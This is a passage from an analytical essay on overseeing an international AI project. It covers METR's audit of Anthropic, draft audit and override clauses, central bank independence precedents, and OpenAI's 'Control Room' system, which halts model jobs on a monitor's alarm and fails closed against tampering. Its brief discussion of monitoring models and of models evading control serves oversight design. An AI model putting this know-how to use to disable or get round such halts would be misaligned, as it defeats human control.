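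Judging a model is much harder than reading a meter, and inspectors lose the skill without practice. Inspectors who visited twice a year and never trained or tested a large model themselves would soon depend on the project's staff to explain what they were looking at. To meet Tucker's condition that outside experts can judge an agency, the members of a secret project would have to find and pay those experts themselves.

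### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is probably the closest thing so far to an outside inspection of a secretive AI laboratory. METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, wanted to find out how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR's own list of what it received: data on the main stages of training and on computing, test scores for unreleased models, and forecasts for a future model.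 METR did not ask to use the unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. On a combined score from many tests, progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before, though other analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

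The access revealed details missing from Anthropic's public report in August, which said that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and described it as more likely too high than too low, but still called a true figure above two plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but said Anthropic might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold.

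Well-informed outsiders without this access had done worse. Mowshowitz points out that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Someone who looks only at released models can still argue that the pace has not changed, apart from one jump.

Readers cannot check METR's conclusion. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR reported that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could help other developers move faster. METR could disclose that the cuts mattered and describe in general terms what was missing, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks.

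Secrecy did not cause this problem in an earlier pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) states that, apart from exceptions it points out, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. That pilot dealt with AI agents that might act against their developers' wishes. Research speed is more awkward to report on, because the best evidence about it is also what a competitor would most like to see.

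Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) makes a reasonable case for the company's practice of giving a few outsiders deep access and letting them publish their conclusions. The company does this because some safety information could help criminals or competitors. Under the terms it announced in October, it cannot veto publication and may demand cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance, as Сизов (2026) reports in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. METR may also say publicly whether it thinks a cut is justified. These terms are better than the ones for the November assessment, although the permitted cuts include information about how the models are built.

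The House of Commons committee that oversees business and science has since asked for the unredacted report. White (2026), who heads Anthropic's business in the UK and Ireland, refused on 4 December. The company broadly accepted METR's findings and conceded that the redactions made them hard to verify. Byrne (2026), the committee's chair, replied the same day and asked for a confidential copy by 11 December. He argued that a reason to withhold information from the public is not a reason to withhold it from a parliamentary committee. The committee can formally demand papers, but the Commons has not fined anyone since 1666.

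Byrne's argument is even stronger for a joint project. Anthropic owns its secrets and competes with other companies, but the project's secrets would belong to its members. They would have good reasons to keep a training method from the public, but almost none to withhold it from inspectors and legislators with security clearance.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, close social ties to AI companies and no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The last objection is the most serious. Partway through METR's assessment, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between safety and making models more capable. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticised redactions. As for personal ties, METR disclosed that one of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic,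 and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the person's work.

Gyges goes too far in dismissing the arrangement, since METR published a figure that was noticeably less reassuring than the company's own. But METR could do this only because Anthropic chose to give it access, whereas a charter can give outside evaluators a right to that access.

Who pays the inspectors also matters. Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, but Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that the company thinks pooled or government funding would be better. In a joint project, the members could pay the inspectors directly.

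### A reporting and audit clause

For the seven-member project, the clause might read:

1. Before each year begins, the members fix a list of measures, the method for each, and the level that counts as a warning. The list covers dangerous abilities, attempts by models to evade control, the pace at which models improve, the share of research that AI does without people, and the computing used. During the year the members may add a measure or tighten a warning level, but not drop or loosen one.
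2. An inspectorate takes the measures. The members employ and pay its staff directly. It has at least twelve inspectors with security clearance, no more than three from one state. Inspectors serve a single term of four years and may not work for the Project or its partners for two years before or after it.
3. Inspectors may use any model, including one still in training, read any record and question any member of staff alone. The Project may not refuse, charge for or end an inspection.
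4. A second team, outside the Project and the inspectorate, shall be able to repeat any test within 30 days without help from the Project's staff. It works in a different state from the Project's main computers, and the members reserve 2 percent of all computing for it.
5. Twice a year the chief executive and the chief inspector report separately to the members. Each then answers questions before a joint committee of the members' parliaments, in public where possible and otherwise before those of its members who have security clearance.
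6. If a measure passes its warning level, the chief executive explains to the members within seven days what happened, what the Project will do and by when. If the second team confirms the result and the measure is still past the level after 90 days, the board votes on whether to dismiss the chief executive. The Project's computing may not increase until the measure returns to the permitted range.
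7. The inspectorate publishes the results within 30 days and its full reports after two years. The Project publishes the board's transcripts and individual votes after five years. Only the inspectorate may withhold details, and only if they would help someone build a weapon, copy a model or attack a computer system. It states whether its conclusions depend on what it withheld. Members of the joint committee with security clearance may read everything at once.
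8. Anyone who works for the Project or a partner may report a danger or a false statement to the inspectorate, the tribunal or the joint committee, with any document that supports the report. No contract or secrecy law may forbid this. If the Project dismisses the person within two years, it must prove to the tribunal that it had another reason. No member may cancel the person's visa because of the report.

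METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 is the reason for fixing the method in advance. A laboratory that chose its method after seeing the data could truthfully report either that progress had barely changed or that it had nearly tripled. Fixed tests become less useful as scores near the maximum, which METR noted was happening with Anthropic's benchmarks. The yearly list lets the members replace such tests, and inspectors should keep some questions secret so that nobody can train a model to pass.

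Employing the inspectors directly guards against capture. The United Nations inspectors who searched Iraq for banned weapons in the 1990s were largely on loan from governments. In early 1999, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used the inspections to spy on Iraq. That same year, the UN replaced the inspection body with one whose inspectors were its own employees. An inspector in an AI laboratory could take home far more valuable secrets than those inspectors could, so the limit of three inspectors from one state is partly a security measure.

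The four-year term addresses a different problem, which is that inspectors can become too deferential to the laboratory. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks, a precedent that is not entirely reassuring. In 2009 the New York Federal Reserve asked David Beim, a finance professor, why its examiners had missed so much before the financial crisis. He found that they were often too deferential to the banks they supervised. Short terms mean the inspectorate regularly loses people who have just learned how the laboratory works, but that drawback seems worth accepting.

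The inspectors need more than access to produce reliable findings. Irene Solaiman of the AI company Hugging Face stressed evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Suppose the list has twenty measures, and each has a 5 percent chance of crossing its warning level by mistake. The chance of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 percent. If a second team's mistakes are independent of the first's, the chance that both raise the same false alarm is 0.25 percent for each measure and about 5 percent for the whole list.

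Requiring agreement also means missing more real problems. If two teams each independently detect 90 percent of dangerous models, both will detect only 81 percent of them. The clause therefore requires an explanation after the first result and reserves the heavier consequences for a confirmed one. In practice the two teams would share some blind spots, so the benefit of requiring agreement is smaller than the arithmetic suggests.

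The second team also creates a security risk, because testing a model in another country means either copying it there or giving testers remote access. Remote access makes theft harder, but the laboratory could interfere with it and supply a tamer model. A guarded copy seems better for the few models whose test results matter most.

The sixth paragraph adds consequences to the Bank of England's letter. Its weakness is that four of the seven members could tighten a warning level to embarrass a chief executive they disliked. Dismissal would still need five directors' votes, though, and the other members could argue for a more sensible level in the next year's list.

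The seventh paragraph takes the final decision on redactions away from the body under inspection. The inspectorate could follow the precedent of METR (2026), which in March 2026 read the full text of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its model Opus 4.6 and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria. METR could only comment on the redactions, whereas the inspectorate could reverse them.

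The last paragraph matters most when everything else has failed. Until 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. The company dropped this practice after it became public. Since January 2026, California has protected some AI developers' employees when they report catastrophic risks. A joint project would employ many foreigners, and the host state could silence them more easily by threatening their right to stay than by threatening their jobs. A trusted official channel makes staff less likely to leak to a journalist or to sell secrets under cover of a safety complaint, though no charter can fully prevent either.

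### Signs of empty reporting

A laboratory can obey every reporting rule and still tell its overseers very little. A report that testers "found no dangerous behaviour" is almost uninformative unless it also gives the number of attempts. If testers run a model 100 times and see no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. A model used a million times a day could then fail 30,000 times a day. Ruling out a failure rate above one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 runs without a failure, and the tests would still have to resemble real use.

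Heavy reliance on staff opinions is another warning sign. METR (2026) judged in May that an Anthropic risk report from February did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because it relied on a survey of people using the model. METR criticised the survey's sample size and the framing of its questions. Staff can also be sincerely mistaken about their own productivity. Brinsa reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them about twelve times faster, while METR estimated the company's overall acceleration at about twofold.

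A result that stays just inside a limit year after year is worth rechecking, especially if the method of calculating it has changed. A figure of 1.97 against a threshold of 2 may be an honest estimate, but the decimal places suggest more certainty than anyone had. Inspectors could compare the confidential and public versions of each report line by line, since a doubt that appears only in the confidential version usually matters.

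The overseers' own behaviour can also show whether oversight is working. Robert Kennedy asked the FBI for an evaluation of the King wiretaps but did not follow up when it failed to send one. If the members' parliaments ask no follow-up questions, or if five years of reports have never led to a change in a budget, a test or a decision to release a model, the reports are probably a formality. If a laboratory meets every target while its staff keep reporting dangers that no target covers, the members should change the targets.

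## Override, emergencies and changing the charter

When a report shows that something has gone wrong, members can question the chief executive, wait for the next budget or bring a charge against a director. These steps take time, and members will sometimes need to reverse a decision within days or change the rules behind it. If that is too easy, the body's independence means little, but if it is too hard, the founders have bound their successors, as the two states did with the Port Authority's covenant.

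### Three charters, from easiest to hardest to change

Berger and de Haan point out that a simple majority in the German parliament could change the Bundesbank Act, whereas changing the constitution required a two-thirds majority. A German government normally has a parliamentary majority, so a chancellor who wanted lower interest rates usually led the coalition that could rewrite the bank's charter.

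The Federal Reserve Act is an ordinary law too, but an American president can't count on getting Congress to change it. Both houses must agree, and the Senate usually needs 60 of its 100 votes to end a debate. If Congress wants a change that the president opposes, it needs two-thirds of each house to override a veto.

The European Central Bank's charter is the hardest to change, because it is set by a treaty that can be amended only if all 27 member states consent. Even small treaty changes are slow. In March 2011 EU leaders agreed to add two sentences to that treaty so that the euro countries could set up a rescue fund, and the sentences took effect in May 2013.

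When lawmakers can't easily change a charter, others end up deciding what it means. In 2012 the ECB announced that it could buy unlimited amounts of troubled governments' bonds. The treaty forbids the bank to lend directly to governments, and critics thought the plan effectively did that. The EU Court of Justice approved it in 2015 and approved a different bond programme in 2018. In 2020 Germany's constitutional court refused to accept the second ruling. Judges, rather than the elected governments that wrote the treaty, had decided how far the bank's powers went. Tucker expected that Europe would eventually have to face the mismatch between the bank's tight mandate and its emergency role.

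The Bundesbank kept its independence for as long as it ran the Deutsche Mark, although by this ranking it should have been the least secure of the three.

### When the Bundesbank and the government disagreed

Berger and de Haan saw two possible reasons why no government had ended the bank's independence. Governments may have thought it worth keeping despite its drawbacks, or they may have known that they could get their way regardless of the law. To find out which, the two economists studied the conflicts of the 1950s and 1960s, using earlier histories, the bank's monthly reports and the unpublished minutes of its council, which the bank sealed for thirty years.

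The worst conflict came before the 1957 law, when the bank still had a different name and a temporary statute that let the federal government delay a council decision for eight days. In mid-1955 the bank raised interest rates, and its officials made sure that newspapers understood this as a warning about government spending. Chancellor Konrad Adenauer's coalition was doing badly in the polls and planned to spend heavily before the 1957 election. When the bank announced another rise in March 1956, the government used its power of delay for the first time, but the bank did not back down.

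Two of Adenauer's ministers then sided with the bank. Ludwig Erhard, the economics minister, wanted to hold down inflation. Fritz Schäffer, the finance minister, had tried in 1950 and 1951 to bring the bank under government control, but now he wanted to protect the money he had saved for rearmament, almost 4 percent of GDP. They quietly drafted a plan with the bank to cool the economy and surprised Adenauer with it in cabinet in mid-May. The next day both ministers attended the council meeting at which the bank raised rates again.

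Adenauer attacked all three in a speech to industrialists in the Gürzenich hall in Cologne. Almost every German newspaper took the bank's side, as did the financial sector and even small-business groups. By the end of May, Adenauer had given in.

Adenauer tried to gain influence through appointments instead. When the 1957 law took effect, he replaced the bank's leadership with Karl Blessing, whom he expected to be closer to the government. By August 1959 newspapers were reporting that the government regretted its choice. The law also let Adenauer appoint enough directors to outvote the regional presidents, but he didn't. Berger and de Haan think he wanted to prevent any single party from dominating the council later.

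In the 1960s the Bundesbank won every dispute over interest rates covered in the paper. In January 1965 the economics minister, Kurt Schmücker, told the bank's council that he doubted a rise was wise but would not delay it. The council raised its main lending rate from 3 to 3.5 percent with only four abstentions. In August, with an election a month away and the government again opposed, it raised the rate to 4 percent by ten votes to nine. In 1967, during a recession, a new economics minister, Karl Schiller, asked for a cut of three-quarters of a point. Two council members agreed with him, but the bank cut by half a point.

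The government had legal authority over exchange rates, and the results there were mixed. In 1961 it raised the value of the mark by 5 percent. Berger and de Haan think the bank had forced the government to act by cutting interest rates while the economy was overheating. The political scientist Ellen Kennedy (1998), in *The Bundesbank*, counts the episode as a defeat for the bank, which had long opposed the change in public. She adds that Erhard had been ready to delay one of the bank's other decisions if the council had not changed its position. In September 1968 the bank itself recommended another revaluation. The chancellor refused, his coalition split over the issue, and a new government raised the mark by 9.3 percent after the 1969 election.

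This evidence is more consistent with governments being deterred by the consequences of interfering than with the bank secretly obeying them. But minutes can't show which proposals members never made because they expected ministers to object. The ten-to-nine vote also suggests that government pressure had influenced some members. Bruno Frey and Friedrich Schneider concluded in 1981 that the bank often gave in.

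Public support seems to explain most of the bank's success. In one survey, Germans rated their trust in it at 2.1 on a scale of 3, compared with 0.6 for the federal government. The bank sought that support by blaming government spending whenever it raised rates. It could also usually find an ally in the cabinet, because ministers and coalition parties disagreed with each other.

### Two disputes in the 1990s

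Chancellor Helmut Kohl overruled the bank on a much bigger question. On 6 February 1990 the bank's president, Karl Otto Pöhl, told reporters in East Berlin that a common currency for the two German states would be premature. That evening Kohl offered East Germany a common currency without telling Pöhl. Kohl wanted to act while the Soviet Union might still allow reunification and before East Germany voted in March.

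The bank then argued for a rate of two East German marks to one western mark. Kohl's government instead converted wages and the first 4,000 marks of most adults' savings at one to one. Pöhl later said he probably should have resigned.

Kohl had decided that Germany would have one currency, but he had not touched the bank's power over interest rates. The federal deficit reached 140 billion marks in 1991, five times its level in 1980, and the bank kept interest rates high to limit the inflation this might cause.

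In 1997 his government backed down on a much smaller matter, its plan to revalue the Bundesbank's gold. According to the foreword to Ellen Kennedy's study, public anger strengthened the bank's position and forced the government to retreat. The government had a parliamentary majority and could have changed the law, but it was also trying to convince Germans that the euro would be as sound as the mark.

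### Was the bank a state within the state?

Helmut Schmidt, chancellor from 1974 to 1982, said in 1996 that the Bundesbank seemed like a state within the state. He had reasons to think so. In February 1981 the bank raised its emergency lending rate from 9 to 12 percent at a single meeting, while Schmidt was trying to reduce unemployment. Its vice-president rebuked the trade unions over their wage demands. Pöhl told the government that nuclear power would be cheaper, a view most of Schmidt's party rejected, though the bank's mandate did not cover energy policy.

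The bank was also hard to observe. Its president did not have to answer to parliament, and although a minister could attend council meetings, the public could not read the minutes for a generation. Schmidt's complaint holds up well on this point.

Helmut Schmidt, the West German chancellor, knew that the Bundesbank's overseers could correct it. In 1978, when the bank resisted his plan to link European currencies, he threatened to change its statute. The two sides then compromised. The link went ahead, and the bank gained more freedom to decide when to support weaker currencies.

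German politicians could also end the Bundesbank's power, and did. In December 1992 parliament approved the Maastricht Treaty by a huge majority, although Ellen Kennedy describes the bank as privately hostile to a common currency. The bank got much of what it wanted in the treaty, including an independent successor and strict conditions for joining, but it lost control of monetary policy in January 1999. Before then, no bondholder or foreign government could have stopped parliament from changing the bank's statute. Robert Moses was also popular, but he had contracts that a legislature could not cancel. The Bundesbank was an unusually powerful political campaigner, which is a problem in an unelected body, but it had not escaped control.

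### Four powers of override

An *override* is the overseers' formal power to suspend or replace an independent body's decision. Four countries wrote quite different overrides into their central bank laws.

| Country | What the government may do | What it must make public | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 1957–1997 | Delay a decision of the bank's council | Nothing | Two weeks |
| Britain, since 1998 | Direct monetary policy in extreme economic circumstances | The order, which goes to parliament | 28 days unless both houses approve, three months at most |
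| Canada, since 1967 | Give the bank a written, specific directive | The directive, at once | The period stated in the directive |
| Australia, under its 1959 act | Decide the bank's policy when the two sides can't agree | The order and both sides' statements | None |

Germany's override was the weakest, because the council could confirm its decision two weeks later, though the delay gave ministers time to argue their case. The Bundesbank (1998) explained that parliament repealed the power, effective 31 December 1997, because it conflicted with European rules on central bank independence. EU law now forbids governments from trying to influence the ECB's decisions, so the euro countries have no override.

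Canada adopted its override power after a fight over who was responsible for monetary policy. James Coyne, governor of the Bank of Canada from 1955, kept credit tight while unemployment rose, and ministers told voters that the bank was responsible. In 1961 the government asked him to resign. He refused, so the House of Commons passed a bill declaring his post vacant. The Senate let him defend himself and rejected the bill, and he then resigned.

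His successor, Louis Rasminsky, took the job on the condition that the bank would run monetary policy, but a government that seriously disagreed could openly direct it and take responsibility. Parliament wrote this arrangement into law in 1967. No minister has issued a directive, and a governor who received one would probably resign. The power has still been useful because ministers who leave a policy in place can no longer claim they had no say in it.

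Australia recently debated whether to abolish the government's power to override the Reserve Bank, which is in section 11 of the Reserve Bank Act. An independent review recommended abolishing it, and the government included the change in the *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Bill 2023* (Parliament of Australia, 2023). AAP's *Door opens for long-delayed Reserve Bank reforms* (2024) reports the reviewers' argument that no government had ever used the power and that removing it would strengthen the bank's independence. Several former governors disagreed. One, Bernie Fraser, called the power a "safety valve" and warned that without it, politicians might find other ways to limit the bank. Grudnoff's *Senate Economics Legislation Committee submission on Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms)* (2024), written for the Australia Institute, a think tank, argues that monetary policy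 is too important for an elected government to give up the final say over it.

The government needed votes in the Senate after the main opposition withdrew its support. The Greens first demanded an immediate cut in interest rates, which the government refused. They then supported the bill in return for keeping section 11, according to InvestorDaily's *RBA slated for 1 March transformation*. The *Treasury Laws Amendment (Reserve Bank Reforms) Act 2024* repealed the section's first subsection and left the override in place.

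Fraser's warning seems right, since Adenauer turned to appointments after he failed to change interest rates. But the power also attracts pressure to use it. The Point's *Recession fears spark calls for Albanese to overturn RBA rate rise* describes demands that the prime minister override an ordinary rate rise. The Point belongs to the Australia Institute, so these demands came partly from people who had fought to keep the power. Britain's law requires "extreme economic circumstances", which would give a minister an easy reason to refuse such demands. Australia's law has no equivalent condition.

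### Why an override should be possible but costly

Susanne Lohmann's *Optimal Commitment in Monetary Policy* (1992) explains why a government might want an override that it never uses. Her model starts from Rogoff's conservative central banker, who keeps inflation low but responds too little when the economy is in serious trouble. Lohmann added a government that can overrule the banker but suffers some harm, such as public embarrassment, when it does.

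In the inflation example used earlier, society puts a weight of 0.5 on output, the banker puts a weight of 0.1 on it, and the government wants 4 points of extra output. Suppose that one year in twenty brings a slump that cuts output by 10 points, and another one in twenty brings a boom that raises it by the same amount.

Let π be the inflation rate that the banker chooses and π_g the rate that the government would choose in the same year. Leaving the banker's choice in place costs the government

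0.75 × (π_g − π)²

If an override imposes a loss of 1.69 on the government, it will overrule the banker only when his inflation rate is more than 1.5 points from the rate it would choose. In an ordinary year the gap is about 1.1 points, so the government does not overrule him. In a slump the government would choose 4.84 percent and the banker, left alone, would choose 1.32 percent. The banker knows that the government would override that rate, so he raises inflation to 3.34 percent, just enough to prevent it.

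| Who decides | Inflation in an ordinary year (%) | Inflation in a slump (%) | Change in output in a slump | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government | 2 | 5.33 | −6.7 | 7.67 |
| Banker, no override | 0.4 | 1.31 | −9.1 | 6.19 |
| Banker, costly override | 0.41 | 3.34 | −7.2 | 6.02 |

An override that carries a penalty for the government gives the best result. Without an override, even the best possible choice of banker would reduce the loss only to about 6.16. If overriding carried no penalty, the government would in effect set policy every year, and the loss would return to 7.67. If the penalty were more than about 9, the banker could ignore the threat of an override.

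In this model the government never has to use its power, because the banker always concedes enough to avoid it. That weakens the Australian reviewers' argument, since an override would go unused whether it worked as a threat or had been forgotten. There is little evidence that the threat changes behaviour. The Bundesbank's retreat in 1961, when Erhard was ready to step in, fits the model, but its decision to raise rates in August 1965 does not, though a two-week delay was a weak threat.

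Lohmann also assumed that both sides see the same slump and differ only in how much they care about it. But ministers and safety experts may disagree about whether a model is dangerous. Real governments can also make an override politically easier by attacking the body for months beforehand. A charter can keep overrides difficult by requiring several governments to sign the order, publish their reasons and print the experts' reply beside them.

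### Rules for emergencies

An agency may be able to help contain a crisis in ways its charter does not allow. In *Unelected Power*, Tucker advises lawmakers to set the procedure for such cases in advance. He says elected politicians should decide whether to extend the agency's powers, and the extension must not damage its main task or its insulation from politics in carrying out that task.

American lending during the pandemic came fairly close to this. In March 2020 Congress gave the Treasury $454 billion to cover losses on Federal Reserve emergency programmes, some of which lent to cities and medium-sized companies. The Treasury secretary, Steven Mnuchin, had to approve each programme. That November he let several of them end on 31 December and asked for the unused money back. The Fed said publicly that it would rather keep them but complied, and Congress then took back most of the money.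 Mnuchin may have acted too early, with the pandemic at its worst, but he had shown that an elected government could end an emergency power over the objections of the body that held it. By contrast, no law set an end date for the Fed's bond purchases, and its holdings are still far larger than before the pandemic.

An emergency could draw an AI laboratory away from its main task. Governments facing a large cyberattack, for example, might ask it to turn its safety testers into a defence team for a few months. The models they had been testing would then go unchecked just when everyone wanted to use them.

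### Expiry dates

An expiry date forces lawmakers to vote on whether a body should continue, and its supporters must then win a majority to keep it, rather than its critics needing one to end it. This ended the First Bank of the United States in 1811, when the Senate split 17 to 17 on renewing its charter and Vice President George Clinton broke the tie by voting against renewal.

A fixed expiry date can also fall at a bad time. If Congress had not removed the twenty-year limit on the Federal Reserve's first charter, the charter would have expired in 1934, just after the worst bank failures in American history. Opponents could then have demanded major concessions in return for renewing it.

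European governments handled an expiry better. They founded the European Coal and Steel Community, which managed those two industries jointly, under a treaty limited to fifty years. The treaty expired on schedule in July 2002. The members had had plenty of time to prepare, and the wider European Community was ready and took over the remaining work and property.

Intelsat, which Forethought prefers as a model for an AGI project, began in 1964 under interim agreements that required its governing committee to report on permanent arrangements within about five years. The permanent agreement took effect late, in 1973, but the members did renegotiate. That is a good precedent for a technology whose importance nobody can judge when the project starts.

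### Stopping a model in 35 seconds

Any power to halt a model depends on a system that can do it. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Control Room* described such a system. It tracks the jobs in which the company's research models produce output, including practice tasks in their training, and stops that output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene.

凤凰网's *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how Control Room halts a job. A monitoring model reads another model's reasoning and actions. If it finds a problem, it can raise an alarm or send the job's identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests more output, the software that runs the model checks whether the job still has permission and, if not, refuses. The halt can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores permissions briefly instead of checking them afresh at every request. OpenAI aims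 to make it immediate.

If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests. This protects against a model or employee trying to disable the system. But anyone who can damage the system can also stop the research, and a hospital that relied on the same system would lose access to its model. OpenAI uses separate arrangements for its public services.

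The system also has limits that matter for a charter. It controls output, so the early stage of training, when a model learns from existing text, would apparently need its own switch. It can't reach a stolen copy of the model. The 35 seconds also doesn't include the time needed to decide, which might be days for seven governments, so some smaller group must be able to act first.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* separates a model's life into research, internal use and public release, with different safeguards for each. A power to halt should cover all three, since a laboratory that could not release a model might keep using it internally.

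### An override and amendment clause

The seven members could combine these powers as follows:

1. The safety board may halt a model, in training or in use, when a measure passes its warning level. Any two members may halt one for a danger that they describe in writing, but no member may join more than one such halt a year. A halt takes effect at once, is public and lasts up to 21 days.
2. The members may extend a halt by a simple majority, for up to 90 days at a time. The inspectorate publishes its findings within 20 days of the first order, and the model may not restart before then.
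3. By five votes, the members may suspend or replace any other decision of the Project or its boards. They publish the order and their reasons within 24 hours, beside the board's reply. The order lapses after 30 days unless the joint committee of the members' parliaments approves it, and after six months in any case. It may not change a test result, end a halt, permit anything outside the mandate or tell a director how to vote.
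4. In an emergency the members may permit an act outside the Project's list of activities, by a vote of three-quarters at 12 hours' notice. The permit names the act, sets a maximum amount of computing and lapses after 30 days. The members may renew it twice. It may not lift a ban or use the staff or budget for safety testing.
5. The safety board, the inspectorate and an office of the members, each in a different state, can each operate the halt system without the Project's staff. If the system fails, the models stop. Essential public services use an older, approved model on separate equipment. The inspectorate tests the system four times a year without notice.
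6. The members review this charter after three years and then every four. It expires after twelve years unless five members renew it. The Project then trains nothing new and has 18 months to hand over its work, under a plan that the members update every two years.
7. Six members may amend this charter by two votes at least 60 days apart, and the amendment binds all. A member that rejects it may leave within a year. The consent of the staff, the directors or a partner is never necessary.

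The clause makes halting quicker than starting because a mistaken halt is usually cheap. At an assumed €3 an hour per processor, leaving the European laboratory's roughly 11,400 planned processors idle for 21 days would cost about €17 million, less than 2 percent of the initial funding. The engineers can save the model and resume work later. Recalling a dangerous model after it has escaped or gone on sale is much harder.

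Governments could still misuse halts to delay a project they dislike or to extract favours. Because each member can join only one halt a year, seven members can form at most three pairs, which together could stop a model for 63 days a year without a majority. That is a noticeable nuisance, but no single government can cause it.

The third paragraph applies Lohmann's idea. Five governments can overrule the board, but they must do so in public and defend the decision to opposition politicians within a month. However, a government with a friendly press would find an override easier than one whose newspapers sided with the board, as German newspapers did in 1956.

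If the members cannot end a halt early, a hostile state could attack during those 21 days, when the halted model might be their best defence. They would have to use an older model or do without one, and accept that a rule against restarting an untested model is most valuable when governments most want to break it. Some governments may refuse to sign a charter with that rule. Letting six votes end a halt would then be a tolerable second choice.

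An emergency permit needs the same three-quarters majority as a permanent addition to the mandate, six votes out of seven, but requires less notice. If emergencies needed fewer votes, members who wanted to enlarge the project would have a good reason to declare one. With two renewals, a permit can last up to 90 days, after which the members must either openly add the activity to the mandate or stop it.

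The expiry rule lets three members end the project by refusing to renew it, so they could demand concessions in the twelfth year. The 18-month handover reduces that pressure, because the old models keep working while the members negotiate. The host state would gain most from an expiry, since it would keep the computers and many of the engineers. The handover plan should therefore specify who receives a copy of each model and which copies the inspectorate will destroy.

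Treaties can allow amendments without unanimity. Changes to the World Health Organization's constitution bind every member once two-thirds have accepted them. At the International Monetary Fund, where votes are weighted, the United States can block an amendment alone. The Fund's members agreed in 2010 to give developing countries more say, but the change didn't take effect until January 2016, mostly because the US Congress was slow to approve it. Requiring six votes out of seven would prevent one member from causing that kind of delay, while still letting any two members block an amendment that the rest want.

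Some national constitutions may not allow other governments to change a country's treaty obligations without its parliament's consent. The right to leave partly answers this objection, and the 60 days between votes give each parliament time to object. Two months is very short by the standards of treaty law. The two-sentence treaty amendment on the euro rescue fund took more than two years, but a laboratory could train several generations of models in that time.

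The staff have no vote, but they could still block a change if nobody else knew how to carry it out, much as Rickover's expertise protected him. The members' office therefore needs its own engineers who can stop the models, move them to another site and restart them there. Before the first review, at least one of the unannounced tests should include a full handover of an older model, so that the members find out early which steps still depend on the laboratory's staff.

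## Testing a draft charter against three failures

The clauses drafted so far give seven states one vote each. A project that included the United States would probably not have equal votes, because Washington would want influence to match its lead in AI. The most detailed published plan for such a project is Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which ends with a draft treaty in plain English. Its author calls it work in progress, expects many specifics to be wrong, and has become more hesitant about whether an international project is desirable. It is still worth testing because most proposals on this scale are too vague to test.

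### The "Intelsat for AGI" sketch

Nine states would found the project. Five of them (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) already share secret intelligence. The other four (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany) supply essential parts of the chip industry. Taiwan would not be a founder, in the hope of making China more willing to join. Other governments and very large companies could buy a stake.

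Members would promise not to train any model with more than 10²⁷ calculations without the project's approval. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise attempt. It would own the resulting models. Non-member countries that kept to the limit would be "in good standing" and would receive a share of the profits, access to some models and a promise that nobody would use AI to violate their sovereignty. Other non-members would lose all AI-related trade.

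Half the computers would be in the United States and half in other founding states. Forethought proposes two physical safeguards against an American takeover. The leaders of all the founding states would have access to kill switches for the data centres. The project would also encrypt each model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and divide them among the nine founders so that at least six would have to act together to unlock them. Both safeguards are in the explanation of the plan but not in the draft treaty.

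The arrangement would be interim. Members would have to agree on permanent terms within five years of AGI's arrival, or by 2045 if that came sooner. If necessary, an expert committee would decide whether AGI had arrived.

### Who can outvote whom

Votes follow shares in the project. The United States gets 52 percent and the other eight founders split 15 percent. Countries in good standing get 10 percent, half of it divided equally and half by population. The remaining 23 percent is for sale, but companies that buy shares get no votes. A simple majority settles most questions, so the United States would decide them alone. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes. These decisions include hiring the developer, limiting the values a model may follow, releasing a model and amending the treaty.

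Forethought doesn't make clear whether the 10 percent carries votes. The draft treaty lists influence over decisions as a benefit of membership, and countries can be in good standing without being members. The table shows both readings, on the assumption that shares without votes don't count towards the total.

| Who buys the 23 percent | Does the 10 percent vote? | Total votes | US share (%) | Two-thirds alone? |
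|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countries | Yes | 100 | 52.0 | No, 14.7 votes short |
| Countries | No | 90 | 57.8 | No, 8 votes short |
| Companies | Yes | 77 | 67.5 | Yes |
| Companies | No | 67 | 77.6 | Yes |

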